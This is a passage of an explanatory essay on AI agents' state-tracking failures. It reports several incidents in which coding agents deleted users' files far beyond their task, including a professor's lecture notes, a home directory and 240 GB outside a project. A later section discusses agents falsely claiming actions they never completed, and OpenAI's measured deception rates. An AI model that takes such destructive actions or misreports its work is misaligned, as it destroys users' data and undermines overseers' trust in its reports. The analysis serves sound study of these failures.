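| While it runs | the script deletes files in the mirror and in the live project | the script deletes only the old copy |
| Afterwards | 55,550 files are gone, 48,218 of them live | the agent has found the damage and tells the developer to stop |

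The deletions also reached the folder where Git, a version-control program, stored the project's history. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

This error most likely came from a missing observation. The agent could have checked which folders were junctions and where they led, since Windows can show this. But a listing that follows junctions would have supported the false belief, because it shows the live files under the mirror's own path, as if they belonged to the copy. The agent had to check where each folder really was, and an ordinary folder name gives no sign that this is necessary.

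The agent may instead have known about the junctions but expected its script to remove the links without following them. In that case it had the correct state but misjudged what its command would do, which is an error in the transition function of the standard model. The four sources of error don't cover this well, because they are based on the assumption that the agent knows the effects of its commands. Testing the script on a folder with a single junction would have revealed the mistake.

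Neither explanation involves losing track over a long sequence. The script deleted about 540 files a second, and the agent couldn't observe anything or reconsider until the script finished. A model that could add thousands of numbers without a mistake could still have written this script. More reasoning beforehand might have led the agent to check for links, but the reports don't show how much it reasoned or what it wrote.

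### The professor's lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes, then went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the entire current syllabus. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, where the files were stored.

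This case is better documented than the September one because Baude posted under his own name and included a screenshot of Claude's message. As translated from Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted the autumn 2026 syllabus and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder, and had not yet restored them. It asked whether Baude would recover them through Dropbox or wanted it to try. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) adds that Claude had found one wrong reference, to pages 484–485, but had not made the corrections.

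The state after the accident is therefore fairly clear, and Claude described it correctly. But the published accounts don't include the command that deleted the files, so we don't know what Claude believed about the state just before running it. Claude might have made temporary copies and then deleted the originals along with them, misunderstood which folder it was in, or written a file-name pattern that matched too much. The first two would be false beliefs about the state, while the third could happen even to an agent that knew where every file was. Listing the files the command would affect might have prevented all three mistakes, if the agent had compared the list with the task.

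Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, groups this case with the September one as examples of a consistent failure, in which an agent's idea of a "copy" or a "test environment" doesn't match the real file system. That explanation fits the September case well, but it is premature for Baude's files, because Cross also notes that neither the model nor the interface is public and that the precise cause remains unclear.

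### Names that mean something else to the computer

Several other reports involve a path or file name that referred to something other than what the agent intended. In November 2025, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, Claude Code mistakenly created a folder whose whole name was a tilde (~). When it later tried to delete that folder, the command line interpreted the tilde as shorthand for the user's home directory, which holds nearly all of a person's files, and deleted that. The agent was right that a folder named ~ existed. Its mistake was about what ~ would mean in the command. (Docker sells software for isolating agents, so it has an interest in such stories, but this one refers to a public bug report.)

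In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex reports that a command meant to remove a small temporary folder apparently emptied the whole workspace. The command passed through two command-line programs before it reached the one that deletes folders, and the user suspects that the folder's name got lost on the way. If so, the agent may have had a correct belief and chosen a sensible action, but the computer carried out a different one. The agent would have had to check how the computer would interpret the command, since inspecting the folder beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

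In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent had a false belief about the state, which it could have corrected by checking the directory's contents, since a home directory looks nothing like a fresh backup.

High reasoning effort doesn't rule out such accidents. The user who posted *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reported that Codex, running GPT-5.4 at the "XHigh" setting, deleted about 240 gigabytes outside the project. The user had earlier moved personal folders such as Downloads and Documents to a second drive, and had asked the agent to move its work there too. This unusual layout may have contributed to the deletion, as the junctions did in September. One accident doesn't show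 that high effort is useless, since the same setting may have prevented many others.

In most laboratory tests of state tracking, such as a file-lock task or a running sum, the agent starts with the correct state and has to follow the changes. In several of these accidents, the agent seems to have been wrong about the starting state or about what a name referred to, and a single command did the damage. Better tracking would not do much to prevent such mistakes. People also report the most dramatic accidents, so smaller tracking errors, such as updating a record twice, may be common without reaching the news.

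### False statements that stay in the context

Watching an agent for hundreds of hours can reveal failures that develop slowly. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played the 1990s adventure game Pokémon Blue, using software built by the independent developer Joel Zhang. The software periodically summarised the history, and the model kept a list of goals. Google reports that false statements about the game sometimes got into the goals and summaries, a problem it calls context poisoning. These errors could take a very long time to correct, and meanwhile the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals.

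One such error concerned guards who block a road until the player gives them a drink. In a later remake of the game the drink must be tea, but in the original a drink from a vending machine works and there is no tea. The model was playing the original and spent many hours looking for tea. Unlike a stale note, this belief had never been true in that version. It came from the model's training, and the search could continue for as long as the written goal remained in place.

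For the second run, the prompt told the model to play like a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Google reports that this avoided several errors of the same kind. This is weak evidence that the new prompt helped, because there were only two runs and the software also changed in other ways between them. The first run is better evidence that a reasoning model can hold a false belief for hours when the belief keeps appearing in its own notes, even though it receives new observations from the game at every step.

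### Mistaken beliefs and false reports

An agent may tell its user "I've moved january.txt into archive" when the file is still in the work folder. It may have missed the error message and be honestly reporting a mistaken belief. Or it may have read the error, noted the failure in its reasoning, and claimed success anyway. Better state tracking could fix the first problem, but the second calls for training that rewards honest reports.

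In both Claude cases, the agent did serious damage and then described it accurately before the user had noticed. A user who learns of a deletion at once has a better chance of recovering the files.

Developers have measured false reports, although their figures usually combine several kinds. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated how often a model's reply misrepresented its reasoning or actions, for example by claiming work it had not done. In typical ChatGPT conversations, the rate was 4.8% for the earlier reasoning model o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Newer models have replaced both. The figures cover ordinary conversations more than long agent tasks, and they depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which can be incomplete.

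OpenAI also removed images from prompts and asked questions about them. o3 answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These answers don't show whether the model failed to detect that the image was missing and guessed from the text, or detected it and answered anyway. Both are reasoning models, so the large improvement suggests that how a model is trained matters a great deal here, beyond whether it reasons at all.

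The software around the model can also cause false reports. In most of the cases of fabricated tool use that Gurram found, the test software had ended the run before the tool could execute, so there was no result for the model to get wrong.

A developer can compare the agent's final message with the tool outputs it had received by then to tell a mistaken belief from a false report. If the outputs never showed the failure, the agent was probably mistaken. If they did, its reasoning may show whether it noticed the failure, but it may also have noticed without mentioning it there. The distinction can also become harder to draw as a task goes on, because a false claim of success stays in the conversation. When the agent reads the claim fifty commands later, or passes it to another agent in a summary, it looks just like a record of something that happened.
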